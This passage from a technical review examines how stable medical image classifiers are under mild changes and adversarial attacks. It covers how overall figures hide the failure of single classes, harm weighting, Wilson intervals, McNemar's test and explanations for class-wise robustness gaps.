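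Kalita and Singh checked this in 84 runs by sorting the images into ten groups of similar margin. Within each group, they measured how well the size of the shift separated right from wrong diagnoses, using the area under the ROC curve (AUROC). AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen right diagnosis scores better than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting half. A perfect score has an AUROC of 1, and random guessing has an AUROC of 0.5. The result was 0.515, which means that mild changes moved right and wrong diagnoses about equally far.

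Confidence was better at finding errors than the consistency score or label stability. On the retinal scans, averaged over four networks, confidence had an AUROC of 0.778, compared with 0.693 for the consistency score and 0.616 for label stability alone. Across all four datasets, label stability was barely better than chance (AUROC 0.508) among diagnoses with a confidence of at least 0.9, whose errors a doctor is least likely to question. The six extra passes through the network also made the computation 8 to 15 times slower. *Failure Detection in Medical Image Classification* (2022) similarly found that none of nine scores tested on six kinds of medical images consistently beat plain softmax confidence.

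Kalita and Singh use the inequality to certify that a diagnosis is stable. For each image in an unlabelled sample, they compute √2 times the largest of the six shifts, then find a threshold that about 95% of these values stay below. A new image is certified as stable if its margin is above the threshold. At most 5% of images should be both certified and unstable, and in the worst of the 84 runs the figure was 0.3%. Certified images, 23.2% of the total, had an overall accuracy of 98.9%, against 82.6% for the others. The remaining 1.1% of certified images were misdiagnosed, and the six mild changes would have altered almost none of those wrong diagnoses.

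The evidence on margins under attack comes from natural images. In *Detecting Brittle Decisions for Free*, Ngnawé, Sahoo and colleagues (2024) studied networks trained to resist perturbations and measured how much an attacker had to change each photograph to flip its label. In nearly all of these networks, photographs with larger margins needed larger changes, with a rank correlation of up to 0.86. The correlation doesn't carry over to ordinary networks, where an attacker can flip practically every image, so there is little to rank.

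### Detecting attacked images

Confidence is no longer a good guide when the clean output is itself corrupted. PGD keeps raising the loss after the diagnosis has changed, which makes the network very confident in the wrong class. Kalita and Singh predicted that stability would help here. They then attacked 14 networks trained on CIFAR-10 photographs, applied the six mild changes to both attacked and unattacked images, and measured how well each score separated the two groups. The table gives overall AUROC on natural images.

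| Budget | Consistency score | Confidence | Movement in the second-last layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2/255 | 0.829 | 0.370 | 0.914 |
| 4/255 | 0.800 | 0.105 | 0.936 |
| 8/255 | 0.726 | 0.023 | 0.888 |

The comparison is a little unfair to confidence at the larger budgets. Treating high confidence as suspicious raises its AUROC at 8/255 from 0.023 to 0.977, higher than anything else in the table at that budget. At 2/255 the same reversal gives only 0.63, so consistency is still better there. An attack that stops as soon as the diagnosis changes would also probably leave no excess confidence to detect.

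Consistency works as a detector because blurring and compression partly erase the perturbation, which brings back the original diagnosis. *AEGIS* (2026) lists a family of detectors based on this instability, including feature squeezing, which coarsens or smooths the image and checks whether the answer changes. Kalita and Singh saw a similar benefit on photographs with heavy random noise, where the consistency score's AUROC for finding errors was 0.05 to 0.11 higher than the margin's. On blurred photographs, it was about 0.04 lower. When they combined the stability measures and confidence into a single detector, the benefit under noise nearly vanished unless the detector had been trained on labelled examples of noise.

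Malatyński and Jaworek-Korjakowska (2026) used random noise to detect attacked medical images in *Robust Detection of Directional Adversarial Attacks in Deep Neural Networks*. They added noise with a standard deviation of 0.03, presumably on the 0–1 scale, and flagged an image if the network's output moved by more than twice its usual spread on clean images. On three two-class tasks (pneumonia in chest X-rays, tumours in brain MRI and disease in fundus images), this flagged an average of 94.8% of attacked images and 3.0% of clean ones. The lowest detection rate was 81.7%, for FGSM on fundus images. These rates pool the two classes, so they don't show whether attacks that hide a disease are harder to detect than attacks that invent one.

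Even with a false-alarm rate of 3.0%, most flagged images will be clean if attacks are rare. If 100 of 100,000 images are attacked, the detector flags about 95 of them along with nearly 3,000 clean images.

All the figures so far come from attacks aimed only at the classifier. Kalita and Singh also built an adaptive attack, one computed with knowledge of the detector. It raises the loss for the true class and at the same time penalises any instability of the new diagnosis under the six changes. A weight λ sets how much stability matters to the attacker. They ran it on four of the CIFAR-10 networks:

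| Budget | λ | Attacks that change the label | AUROC of the consistency score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4/255 | 0 | 98% | 0.81 |
| 4/255 | 1 | 70% | 0.67 |
| 4/255 | 5 | 6% | 0.09 |
| 8/255 | 0 | 100% | 0.76 |
| 8/255 | 1 | 86% | 0.67 |
| 8/255 | 5 | 9% | 0.05 |

At λ = 5 the attacked images look more stable than clean ones, but few attacks still change the label. The middle setting is more worrying because, at 8/255, an attacker can keep 86% of the successes and also push the detector's performance a good part of the way towards chance. Kalita and Singh tested only this form of attack, with 20 steps, and do not claim that the trade-off would hold for a better one.

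### Stable errors on retinal scans

OCTMNIST has four classes: choroidal neovascularisation (abnormal blood vessels growing under the retina), diabetic macular oedema (swelling at the centre of the retina), drusen (small deposits under the retina) and normal. Kalita and Singh took seven networks pretrained on natural photographs and trained only a new last layer on the scans. Overall accuracy on the 1,000 test scans ranged from 57.1% to 65.6%, while label stability ranged from 91.3% to 93.5%. Without the rotation, which had no effect at this image size, stability would be about 90% to 92%.

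Even these overall figures set a minimum for the number of stable errors. ResNet-18 misdiagnosed 37.1% of the scans, and each change flipped 8.7% of all diagnoses on average. If every flip had been on a misdiagnosed scan, 28.4% of all scans, or more than three quarters of the errors, would still have kept a wrong diagnosis.

One possible explanation is that features learned from photographs don't suit retinal scans. Kalita and Singh tested it by training ResNet-18 in other ways:

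| Training of ResNet-18 | Overall accuracy | Label stability | Consistency-accuracy gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last layer only | 62.9% | 91.3% | −0.301 |
| All layers, starting from photographs | 74.2% | 87.7% | −0.156 |
| From scratch on retinal scans | 75.3% | 95.3% | −0.206 |

The network trained from scratch had no pretraining on photographs, yet its gap is still large. Stopping its training early, at about the accuracy of the first network, gave a gap of −0.331, no better than the first network's, so unsuitable features from photographs can't be the whole explanation. The table also shows that stability and accuracy are only loosely connected, since training all the layers raised accuracy by 11 points but lowered stability by almost 4.

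### The part played by class shares

The training scans were 47.2% normal, 34.4% neovascularisation, 10.5% macular oedema and 8.0% drusen, while each class made up a quarter of the test set. This difference is called label shift, assuming that scans of each class look the same in both sets.

By Bayes' theorem, the probability of a class given an image is proportional to how common such images are in that class, multiplied by the class's share of the data. A network learns the class shares of its training data. Ignoring the other two classes, suppose a scan's features are twice as common among drusen scans as among normal ones. With the training shares, drusen gets a weight of 2 × 8.0 = 16 and normal gets 47.2, so the network gives normal a probability of 75%. With equal shares, drusen would be more likely, at 67%.

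The wrong answer is also stable. Its margin is ln(47.2 / 16), or about 1.08, so by the inequality above, only a logit shift of at least 0.76 could change it.

Kalita and Singh corrected for this by adding ln(test share / training share) to each logit. This adds ln(25 / 8.0), or +1.14, for drusen and −0.64 for normal, which is enough to change the diagnosis of the example scan to drusen. Over all the retinal networks they corrected, the mean gap shrank by about 40%, from −0.264 to −0.162. Drusen recall rose from 14% to 53%. They don't explain the rest of the gap.

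The correction used the true disease shares in the test set, but a hospital rarely knows the true shares among its patients. *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* (2025) attributes changes in disease shares to seasons, public health measures, demographic change and new clinical practices. Statistical methods can estimate the current shares from unlabelled images, but correcting with such an estimate shrank the gap only to −0.224, a recovery of about 15%.

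On the validation scans, which have the same class shares as the training scans, the gap almost vanished for the two networks with all layers retrained (−0.021 and +0.002). The networks were probably no better at recognising drusen, however. If drusen scans look the same in both sets, each network recognises the same share of them, and the overall figure improves only because there are fewer drusen scans to miss.

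Kalita and Singh then produced the same effect deliberately on natural images. They removed most of the birds and cats from the CIFAR-10 training data and tested ResNet-18 on equal numbers of every class. The recall and stability columns cover birds and cats together:

| Bird and cat images kept for training | Recall | Label stability |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 77% | 87% |
| 10% | 48% | 81% |
| 2% | 9% | 82% |

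Recall fell by 68 points and stability by only 5.

A model can give stable answers without using the image. Sadanandan and Behzadan (2026), in *Consistent but Dangerous*, tested models that answer written questions about chest X-rays, perturbing the wording of the questions instead of the images. One model, LLaVA-Rad, changed its answer to only 1.5% of the questions when they were reworded. Its answers to the other 98.5% also stayed the same when the X-ray was removed. The right answer was "yes" for 81% of the questions, so the model's accuracy of 82.6% was hardly better than always answering "yes".

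In another of their models, the share of answers that did not depend on the image varied widely by finding: it was 80.4% for an enlarged heart and zero for infiltrates (hazy patches in the lung). *PSF-Med* (2026) describes a similar pattern in MedGemma-27B, which had the lowest flip rate under rewording (9.4%) and gave the same answer 85.0% of the time when a blank grey image replaced the original.

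### Which two figures belong together

Some hospitals might use stability as a filter and send only unstable diagnoses to a doctor. This filter would miss every diagnosis that is stable but wrong. *Measuring consistency via ensemble margin and local prediction variability* (Banerjee, Marrinan and Sarwate, 2026), which studies text and tabular data, uses the term "audit risk" for a wrong prediction that such a filter lets through.

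Each class's consistency C should therefore appear beside its clean accuracy A, measured on the same images. At most A of the class can be both stable and correct, so at least C − A must be stable errors. For the birds and cats in the last row of the table, at least 82 − 9 = 73% of the images are stable errors under an average mild change.

The same calculation for a retinal disease requires an assumption, because Kalita and Singh give no stability figure for drusen or any other retinal class. They report a drusen recall of 12% for the ResNet-18 with only its last layer trained, and state only that wrong diagnoses of drusen scans were as stable as any others. If consistency on drusen scans was close to the overall 91%, then at least 79% of these scans had a wrong diagnosis that an average mild change did not alter.

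## How an overall figure hides the failure of one class

The figure of 79% for drusen holds only if that class is about as stable as the others. An average mild change flips 8.7% of all diagnoses, and drusen scans made up a quarter of the test set. If every flip fell on a drusen scan, 34.8% of those scans would change diagnosis. Drusen consistency could therefore be as low as 65.2%, and the share of stable errors as low as 53%.

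The overall figure leaves this open because it is an average in which large classes count more. With n_k test cases in class k and N cases in total,

C_overall = (n_1/N) · C_1 + (n_2/N) · C_2 + … + (n_K/N) · C_K.

Each product n_k · C_k is the number of cases in class k that keep their diagnosis, so the formula sums these cases and divides by N. It also works for clean and robust accuracy. Overall retention needs different weights, because only correctly diagnosed cases count. The formula also fails when one image belongs to several classes, as with chest X-rays that show several findings.

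In an invented example, a skin classifier is tested on 950 benign and 50 malignant lesions. After a perturbation, 912 of the benign lesions (96%) and 20 of the malignant ones (40%) keep their diagnosis, so overall consistency is 93.2% (932 of 1,000). If every malignant lesion changed diagnosis, the overall figure would still be 91.2%.

How much an overall figure reveals about a class depends on the class's share of the test set, w. In the worst case all the flips fall in that class, so

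C_k ≥ 1 − (1 − C_overall) / w.

For the malignant lesions, w is 5%, so an overall consistency of 93.2% does not guarantee any minimum consistency for that class. The overall figure would have to reach 97% to guarantee the 40% in the example.

According to Curl and colleagues, most work on medical images judges robustness mainly by attack success rate. This rate can also hide the failure of one class when it is calculated over all classes together.

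### What other summaries leave out

Suppose a second classifier keeps the diagnosis of 855 benign lesions (90%) and 40 malignant ones (80%).

| Consistency | Classifier 1 | Classifier 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Benign (950 cases) | 96% | 90% |
| Malignant (50 cases) | 40% | 80% |
| Overall | 93.2% | 89.5% |
| Macro average | 68% | 85% |
| Worst class | 40% | 80% |

The overall figure is the right one for predicting how many diagnoses will change in a clinic with the same mix of patients. By that measure, the first classifier is better, with 68 changes against 105 for the second.

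The macro average is the mean of the per-class consistency figures, just as balanced accuracy is the mean of per-class recall. It can still hide one class's failure when there are many classes. With six classes at 95% and one at 5%, the macro average is 82.1%. If the macro average over K classes is M, the lowest class figure is at least K·M − (K − 1), because no other class can exceed 100%.

Balanced accuracy can hide the failure of one class too, because it is the average of the per-class accuracies. Mouton and colleagues also trained networks on perturbed medical images to make them more robust, then tested them with AutoAttack at 4/255. On PneumoniaMNIST, which has two classes, balanced accuracy fell from 83.68% to 73.85%, so each class must have a robust accuracy of at least 47.7%. On OCTMNIST, which has four classes, it fell from 72.60% to 59.00%, so one class could have a robust accuracy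 of zero if the other three averaged 78.7%.

The worst-class figure is the lowest value among the classes. It shows whether any class fails, but not how many do. Seven classes at 40% have the same worst-class figure as one class at 40% and six at 95%. It also gives a failure on harmless moles the same weight as a failure on melanomas.

*GF-Score* (Shah, Visavadiya and Padala, 2026) combines an average with a penalty for unequal classes. It applies this measure to 17 defended networks on CIFAR-10 and five on ImageNet, a much larger set of photographs with 1,000 classes. An image's robustness score is a lower bound on the size of the perturbation needed to change a correct answer, or zero if the network misclassifies the unaltered image. The method averages the scores within each class, takes the mean of those class averages and subtracts half the gap between the highest and the lowest.

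The penalty moves one CIFAR-10 network, listed as Augustin2020, from second place to fifth, because its score is 0.652 for automobiles and only 0.218 for cats. Wu2020, which has the smallest gap of all at 0.111, rises from 16th to 14th.

Wu2020's gap is small, but so are all of its scores, which range from 0.047 for dogs to 0.158 for its best classes. Its highest score is 3.4 times its lowest, compared with 3.0 times for Augustin2020. The Gini coefficient, a standard measure of relative inequality that Shah and colleagues also report, is also higher for Wu2020 (0.194 against 0.142). Part of their finding that more robust networks have larger gaps between classes may therefore reflect larger scores.

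The penalised score can also fall when one class improves and no other class gets worse. With ten classes, raising the best class by 0.10 raises the mean by 0.01 but the penalty by 0.05, so the network gets a lower score.

### Weighing changes by their harm

An overall figure counts every change of diagnosis equally, although a change from malignant to benign may delay treatment for cancer and a change from benign to malignant may lead to an unnecessary biopsy. Harm weights make such differences explicit. If h_k is the harm of a changed diagnosis in class k, the harm-weighted consistency is

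C_harm = Σ h_k · n_k · C_k / Σ h_k · n_k.

Suppose doctors consider a changed diagnosis ten times as harmful for a malignant lesion as for a benign one. With malignant lesions weighted accordingly, the first classifier scores (912 + 10 × 20) / (950 + 10 × 50), or 76.7%. The second scores higher, at (855 + 10 × 40) / 1,450, or 86.6%, although its overall consistency is lower.

Nobody can measure the factor of ten precisely, but the second classifier remains preferable at much lower values. The first classifier changes 38 benign and 30 malignant diagnoses, and the second changes 95 and 10. If a changed malignant diagnosis is h times as harmful as a changed benign one, the total harms are 38 + 30h and 95 + 10h, which are equal at h = 2.85. Anyone who considers a changed malignant diagnosis at least three times as harmful should therefore prefer the second classifier.

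The macro average also implies a harm weight, which nobody chose. It gives 50 malignant lesions as much influence as 950 benign ones, so each malignant lesion counts 19 times as much as a benign one. In a test set with 500 lesions of each kind, every lesion would count equally. The implied judgement about harm therefore changes with the class balance of the test set.

One weight per class is still crude, because the harm depends on which wrong diagnosis the patient gets, and a changed diagnosis can also correct an error. A finer method gives each pair of true class and diagnosis its own harm score. For a patient with a mass, for example, "no finding" might score 10, "pneumothorax" 3 and the correct diagnosis 0. Of the 100 patients with a mass in the transition table, 14 received "no finding" and 6 received "pneumothorax" before the attack, for a total score of 158. After the attack, those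 counts were 28 and 10, which raised the total by 152 to 310.

This calculation needs only the confusion matrices from before and after the attack, so readers can do it for many papers that don't publish a transition table. A stable error adds the same amount to both totals and cancels out of the difference, so a report should give the original 158 units alongside the 152.

### Glioma and meningioma under one attack

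Few papers report flip rates for individual diagnoses. *From Classification to Clinical Trust* (Pagonis, Plomaritis and colleagues, 2026) gives them for two types of brain tumour on MRI scans, gliomas and meningiomas. Gliomas infiltrate the brain tissue and need urgent treatment. Meningiomas usually form a distinct mass outside the brain tissue, and doctors commonly treat them less aggressively.

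Pagonis and colleagues used scans from BraTS 2023, a public collection assembled from several hospitals. They used 1,801 patients for training and validation and held out 450 for testing, 250 with glioma and 200 with meningioma. Their network, a three-dimensional version of ResNet-34, receives four kinds of MRI scan for each patient. Each scan is resized to 128 points along each axis, giving about 8.4 million input values per patient.

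On the unaltered scans, the network recognised 234 of the 250 gliomas (93.6%) and 197 of the 200 meningiomas (98.5%), for an overall accuracy of 95.8%. Pagonis and colleagues then perturbed the scans with FGSM at three budgets and counted how many diagnoses changed:

| ε (standardised intensities) | Overall flip rate | Glioma | Meningioma |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 6.9% | 5.7% | 8.3% |
| 0.03 | 56.7% | 33.9% | 83.4% |
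| 0.05 | 74.3% | 53.7% | 98.5% |

In a control, perturbations of the same size in random directions changed no diagnosis at any of the three budgets, so the flips depend on the direction of the perturbation and not just its size.

At ε = 0.03, the overall rate of 56.7% hides a large difference between the two tumours. About a third of the glioma diagnoses changed, compared with about five in six of the meningioma diagnoses. Accuracy on unperturbed scans would have suggested that gliomas were more vulnerable to perturbation, because the network recognises them less well than meningiomas.

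The overall flip rate also depends on the mix of patients. If 90% of the patients had glioma, it would be 0.9 × 33.9 + 0.1 × 83.4, or about 39%. If 10% had glioma, it would be about 78%. Two hospitals with these mixes could therefore report overall flip rates about 40 points apart for the same software under the same attack, even though each class's rate was the same at both. This assumes that the scans within each class are similar at the two hospitals.

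Pagonis and colleagues first standardised the intensities for each patient and each kind of scan by subtracting the mean and dividing by the standard deviation, so ε = 0.03 means 3% of one standard deviation. On a scan with a standard deviation of 50 grey levels, that would be 1.5 grey levels, whereas ε = 0.03 on the 0–1 pixel scale would be about 7.7 grey levels. It would therefore be a mistake to treat their budget as equivalent to 8/255, even though both are about 0.03.

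The perturbation's size in the original units also varies from patient to patient, but this probably doesn't explain the gap between the tumours. When Pagonis and colleagues tried to predict the tumour from the means and standard deviations alone, they did no better than chance on the test patients (AUROC 0.51).

#### Why only 420 patients count

The table covers 420 of the 450 held-out patients. Pagonis and colleagues report 391, 182 and 108 unchanged diagnoses at the three budgets. Dividing 391 by 1 − 0.069, the fraction unchanged at the first budget, gives 420, and the other two rows give the same total.

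According to an appendix, the difference arises because the flip rates cover only patients whom the network had diagnosed correctly with a confidence above 0.9. They exclude the 19 misdiagnosed patients and another 11 whose diagnosis was correct but less confident. In the notation used here, the rates are therefore 1 − V for a confident subset, not 1 − C for the whole class.

The percentages and the counts of unchanged cases fit 227 gliomas and 193 meningiomas. At ε = 0.03, that means 77 changed glioma diagnoses and 161 changed meningioma diagnoses. These counts make it possible to put limits on the consistency of all 450 patients, whatever happened to the 30 who are missing:

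| ε = 0.03 | Known to keep their diagnosis | Unknown | Consistency of the whole class |
|---|---|---|---|
| Glioma (250) | 150 | 23 | 60.0% to 69.2% |
| Meningioma (200) | 32 | 7 | 16.0% to 19.5% |
| All (450) | 182 | 30 | 40.4% to 47.1% |

Even in the least favourable case, the network's results for the two tumours differ by 40 points. Including only confident diagnoses makes its performance look slightly different from what it would be across all patients, but doesn't create the gap.

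A more serious doubt concerns the data. The glioma and meningioma scans in BraTS 2023 come from separate collections, and no record shows which hospital supplied which scan. Even healthy tissue far from the tumour looks different in the two groups. On one kind of scan, the average intensities in the test set differ by 1.14 standard deviations. The network may partly be recognising the source of a scan, in which case some of the gap would belong to the collections and not to the tumours. (Why classes differ at all is a larger question.)

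Pagonis and colleagues also tested only one trained network, the best of four on the validation data, with a one-step attack. A stronger attack would presumably change more glioma diagnoses at ε = 0.03. It could change at most 32 more meningioma diagnoses, so the gap between the two classes might well shrink.

### When every image gets the same diagnosis

One class can look perfectly stable because the classifier has stopped distinguishing between classes. In *Improving Robustness and Reliability in Medical Image Classification*, Shen, Huang and colleagues (2023) tested networks on 700 chest X-rays, about half from patients with tuberculosis. ResNet-50 diagnosed 99.93% of the unaltered images correctly. The researchers then added heavy random noise with a standard deviation of 1.00, which was not an adversarial attack because the noise wasn't computed to mislead the network. ResNet-50 called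 every noisy image "Healthy", and its overall accuracy fell to 50.38%.

Shen and colleagues don't report consistency by class, but these figures let us infer it almost exactly. The network classified nearly every healthy patient as "Healthy" both with and without the noise, so consistency for that class is close to 100%. For tuberculosis it is close to 0%, because nearly every patient had a correct diagnosis that changed once the noise was added. Results for the healthy class alone would suggest that the network is immune to noise.

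A network that calls almost everyone healthy has an overall accuracy of about 50% on a balanced test set, which at least suggests that something is wrong. In a screening programme where 1% of people have tuberculosis, the same network would have an accuracy and a consistency of about 99%. The macro average would stay near 50% in both settings, but it would also be 50% if the network diagnosed everyone with tuberculosis, so it doesn't show which patients are at risk.

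The column totals of the confusion matrix show this kind of collapse, since one column contains all the cases. Under attack, the brain MRI network mostly predicted glioma, but not for every patient. At ε = 0.05 it misclassified 190 of 193 meningiomas as gliomas, but also 122 of 227 gliomas as meningiomas. It therefore diagnosed glioma in 295 of the 420 patients, or 70%.

### How much a small class can mislead

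Reporting every class separately has a price: each figure rests on fewer patients. The Wilson interval shows how uncertain a share is. If a share p of n cases keep their diagnosis, the interval is

[ p + z²/(2n) ± z · √( p(1 − p)/n + z²/(4n²) ) ] / (1 + z²/n),

with z = 1.96 for 95% confidence. If researchers drew new patients from the same population again and again, about 95% of the intervals computed this way would contain the true share. For a measured consistency of 80%, the interval narrows slowly:

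| Cases in the class | 95% interval | Half-width |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 63% to 90% | 14 points |
| 100 | 71% to 87% | 8 points |
| 400 | 76% to 84% | 4 points |

Halving the width takes about four times as many patients, which is hard to achieve for a rare disease.

The simpler textbook interval, p ± 1.96 · √(p(1 − p)/n), is unreliable when p is near 0% or 100%. If all 30 patients keep their diagnosis, its width is zero, which wrongly implies that 30 patients are enough to prove perfect stability. Wilson's interval for the same data runs from 89% to 100%.

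A macro average is fairer to small classes than the overall figure, but it is less reliable because it gives their uncertain results as much weight as those of larger classes. In the earlier example, the 40% measured for the 50 malignant lesions has an interval from 28% to 54%, while the 96% for benign lesions is accurate to within about 1.3 points. Since the malignant figure counts for half of the macro average, the macro average has a margin of error of nearly 7 points, compared with 1.4 for the overall figure.

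For the brain tumours at ε = 0.03, the interval for the flip rate is 28% to 40% for glioma and 77% to 88% for meningioma, so chance can't account for the difference. At ε = 0.01, the smallest budget, the intervals are 3% to 10% and 5% to 13%. They overlap so much that the difference between 5.7% and 8.3% is no evidence that the tumours differ. Testing only at that budget would not have revealed the difference seen at ε = 0.03.

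Many class-level results rest on less data. *Adversarial Fragility and Language Vulnerability in Clinical AI* (2026), an audit of chest X-rays with 50 images per class, has a margin of error of about 12 points on its class figures. *SERA-Net*, another brain MRI classifier, was tested under ordinary image changes on one scan per class, and only the glioma scan failed. That is too little evidence to contradict the result for meningioma. A single failure is compatible with a true success rate anywhere from 0% to 79%, and applying fifteen different changes to the same scan still tests only one patient.

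These intervals also treat the trained network as fixed, so they show how the results might differ with other patients but not with a new training run of the same kind of network.

### Why the lowest figure is usually too low

The worst-class figure also tends to be too low by chance, and an ordinary confidence interval doesn't correct this. If seven diseases each have a true consistency of exactly 80% and 30 test patients, some will score above 80% and others below. The lowest of the seven scores has an expected value of 69.8%, and in 62% of such tests at least one class will score 70% or less.

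Each class's figure is correct on average, but the lowest one tends to be too low because it was chosen for being the lowest. This bias shrinks as the number of patients per class increases, with the expected minimum rising from about 75% at 100 patients to 77% at 400. The bias grows with the number of classes, so a network with 20 diagnoses will tend to have a lower worst-class figure than one with three, even if every diagnosis is equally stable.

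The gap between the best and worst class is biased upwards for the same reason. In the imagined test, seven equally stable classes would have an expected gap of nearly 20 points, so a gap of that size from 30 patients per class does not show that the classes differ.

Small samples affect some of the results in *GF-Score*. On ImageNet, two networks have a worst-class score of 0.000, but the 50,000 test images include only 50 for each of the 1,000 classes. The lowest of 1,000 noisy scores almost certainly makes its class look worse than it really is. The CIFAR-10 result is more reliable, because each class has 1,000 images and cats have the lowest score in 13 of the 17 networks. If the classes were equally robust, the same one would be very unlikely to score lowest so often.

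The simplest remedy is to name the class of interest, such as melanoma, before the test and report its figure whether or not it is the lowest. Researchers who want to find the weakest class can use half of the patients to choose it and the other half to measure it. This figure is unbiased, but it is based on only 15 of 30 patients.

A third remedy is to widen the intervals until all of them are likely to contain their true values at once. With seven classes, each interval needs a confidence level of 1 − 0.05/7, or 99.3%, which raises z from 1.96 to 2.69. For a class with 30 patients and a score of 80%, the half-width grows from 14 to about 20 percentage points. If the upper end of the lowest class's interval is still below the required standard, that class has probably failed it.

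Shah and colleagues use Hoeffding's inequality for the same purpose. For a share between 0 and 1 it gives a margin of

√( ln(2K/δ) / (2n) ),

where δ is the accepted chance that at least one of the K intervals is wrong. With seven classes, 30 patients each and δ = 0.05, the margin is 31 points. It is so wide because the inequality assumes only that each value has a fixed range, while the Wilson interval uses the fact that a diagnosis either stays the same or changes.

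### Comparing two defences on the same patients

Researchers usually test two defences on the same images, so the comparison should account for this pairing. Suppose 100 patients have a melanoma, and 72 of them keep their diagnosis under attack with defence A and 80 with defence B. Treating these as two separate groups of 100 gives a p-value of about 0.18, which would be weak evidence for B. The p-value is the probability of a difference at least this large if the defences were equally good.

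McNemar's test looks at the individual patients instead. The 80 and 72 might come from this table:

| | B: same diagnosis | B: changed diagnosis | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: same diagnosis | 70 | 2 | 72 |
| A: changed diagnosis | 10 | 18 | 28 |
| Total | 80 | 20 | 100 |

The two defences have the same result for 88 patients, so only the other 12 can show which is better. B does better on 10 of them. If the defences were equally good, each of these 12 patients would be as likely to favour A as B. The chance of a split at least as uneven as 10 to 2, in either direction, would then be 158 in 4,096 (p = 0.039).

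The totals alone don't determine this result. If 60 patients had kept their diagnosis under both defences, 12 only under A and 20 only under B, the totals would again be 72 and 80. But a fair coin tossed 32 times often gives a split at least as uneven as 20 to 12 (p = 0.22). A paper that compares two defences should therefore report, for each class, how many patients kept their diagnosis only under the first and how many only under the second.

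A defence can also come out ahead on this test because its wrong diagnoses stay the same under attack, so researchers should repeat the test with robust accuracy, which counts the patients diagnosed correctly after the attack. Each defence needs its own adaptive attack, because perturbations computed against defence A may have little effect on defence B.

Testing seven classes makes it more likely that at least one p-value will be small by chance. Holm's correction allows for this by sorting the p-values and comparing the smallest with 0.05/7, the next with 0.05/6 and so on, stopping at the first that exceeds its threshold. Pagonis and colleagues used it with McNemar's test to compare methods of highlighting the tumour on a scan, though not to compare flip rates. In the melanoma example, a p-value of 0.039 would be convincing if melanoma were the only class tested, but as the smallest of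 seven p-values it would have to be below 0.0071.

Small classes can hardly meet that standard. Even if one defence does better on every patient where the two differ, they must differ on at least nine patients for p to fall below 0.0071. In a class of 30, that means one defence must beat the other by at least 30 percentage points.

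## Why some diagnoses are easier to change than others

The gap between glioma and meningioma is too large to be due to chance, and researchers have proposed four causes for gaps like this. A class may closely resemble another, be hard to recognise even without an attack, or have few training examples, or the attack may push images towards one diagnosis and leave cases that already have it unchanged. The experiments on resemblance and difficulty described below all used natural images. The medical studies offer evidence on rarity and on the diagnosis the attack pushes images towards, but they record which diagnoses changed and don't vary one cause at a time.

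### Classes that resemble each other

CIFAR-10 has equally many training images of cats, dogs, cars and its seven other classes, yet networks recognise some classes much better than others. In *Robustness May Be at Odds with Fairness*, Benz, Zhang and colleagues (2020) tested whether the strong and weak classes depend on the network. They subtracted each network's overall accuracy from its accuracy on each class, then compared the resulting profiles by cosine similarity (1 means the same shape, 0 means unrelated). Profiles from different network designs had similarities above 0.93 on CIFAR-10 and above 0.88 on ImageNet. Changing the training procedure affected the profiles even less. The exception was a set of handwritten digits, on which the profiles of two simple networks had a similarity of only 0.64.

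Most of these profiles describe accuracy on unperturbed images. In CIFAR-10, cats were still the class with the lowest accuracy under an adversarial perturbation, but accuracy was lower for dogs than for cats under most natural corruptions, such as frost.

Benz and colleagues concluded that the cause lies mainly in the data, and suggested that a class is weak when another class shares its features. Cats and dogs had the lowest accuracies, and the network mistook cats for dogs about as often as dogs for cats. In CIFAR-100, which sorts 100 classes into 20 groups, the network often confused classes within the "people" group with each other but almost never with reptiles. *Analysis and Applications of Class-wise Robustness in Adversarial Training* (2021) describes the same symmetry under attack on six sets of natural images, with almost no dogs classified as trucks. *Towards Fair Class-wise Robustness*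 (2025) compared distances between classes inside a network. Cats were closer to dogs, birds and deer than to cars and trucks, and attacks caused more confusion between nearby classes.

This evidence is partly circular. A network that can't tell cats from dogs will both mix them up and place them close together, so the two observations may reflect the same fact. A better test would be to remove the dogs from the data and check whether cats become more stable. Resemblance between two classes also can't explain why one is easier to change than the other, although cats may be less stable because more classes are close to them.

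### Difficult classes

Xu, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *To be Robust or to be Fair*, trained the same type of network twice on CIFAR-10, once normally and once with adversarial training, which fits the network to images perturbed during training. They then attacked both networks with PGD at 8/255. The ordinary network misclassified every attacked image, so it showed no class differences at this perturbation size. The table gives per-class figures for the natural images. Its last two columns follow from the published errors if every clean error counts as a failure under attack.

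| Class | Clean error, ordinary training | Clean error, adversarial training | Robust error, adversarial training | Retention | Consistency |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | 11.3% | 34.8% | 82.7% | 27% | 17% to 52% |
| Dog | 10.0% | 26.9% | 66.4% | 46% | 34% to 61% |
| Ship | 3.5% | 6.4% | 40.8% | 63% | 59% to 66% |
| Car | 1.8% | 6.1% | 34.3% | 70% | 66% to 72% |

Even the highest possible consistency for cats is well below the lowest possible consistency for cars. The classes that were hardest for the ordinary network also lost the most clean accuracy under adversarial training and gained the least robustness. Adversarial training lowers accuracy in general, but Xu and colleagues used a simple mathematical model with two classes to show that the wider gap between classes need not be a by-product of that decline.

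#### The two-Gaussian model

Each case in the model is a list of d numbers, and both classes are equally common. In the compact class, the numbers follow a Gaussian distribution centred on −η with standard deviation σ. In the spread-out class, the Gaussian is centred on +η with standard deviation Kσ, where K is greater than 1. All d numbers are equally informative, so the best linear classifier adds them up and compares the total with a threshold, which reduces the problem to one dimension.

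Take d = 1, η = 2, σ = 1 and K = 2, which are invented values. The compact class then has its centre at −2 and a standard deviation of 1, and the spread-out class has its centre at +2 and a standard deviation of 2. Ordinary training puts the boundary t where the two curves cross, because moving it either way would add more errors than it removes:

exp(−(t + 2)²/2) = ½ · exp(−(t − 2)²/8), which gives t = −0.34.

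Measured in each class's own standard deviations, this boundary is 1.66 from the centre of the compact class but only 1.17 from the centre of the spread-out class. The classifier therefore misclassifies 4.8% of the compact class and 12.1% of the spread-out class.

If an attacker can move every case by up to ε = 1, the worst attack moves each case one unit towards the other class. A classifier trained for robustness must therefore separate the same two curves with their centres at −1 and +1. At the old boundary, the shifted compact curve is about twice as high as the shifted spread-out one, so moving the boundary slightly to the right classifies about two more compact cases correctly for each additional spread-out case it gets wrong. The shifted curves cross at t = +0.24.

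| Boundary | Class | Clean error | Error under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary (−0.34) | Compact | 4.8% | 25.5% |
| Ordinary (−0.34) | Spread-out | 12.1% | 25.1% |
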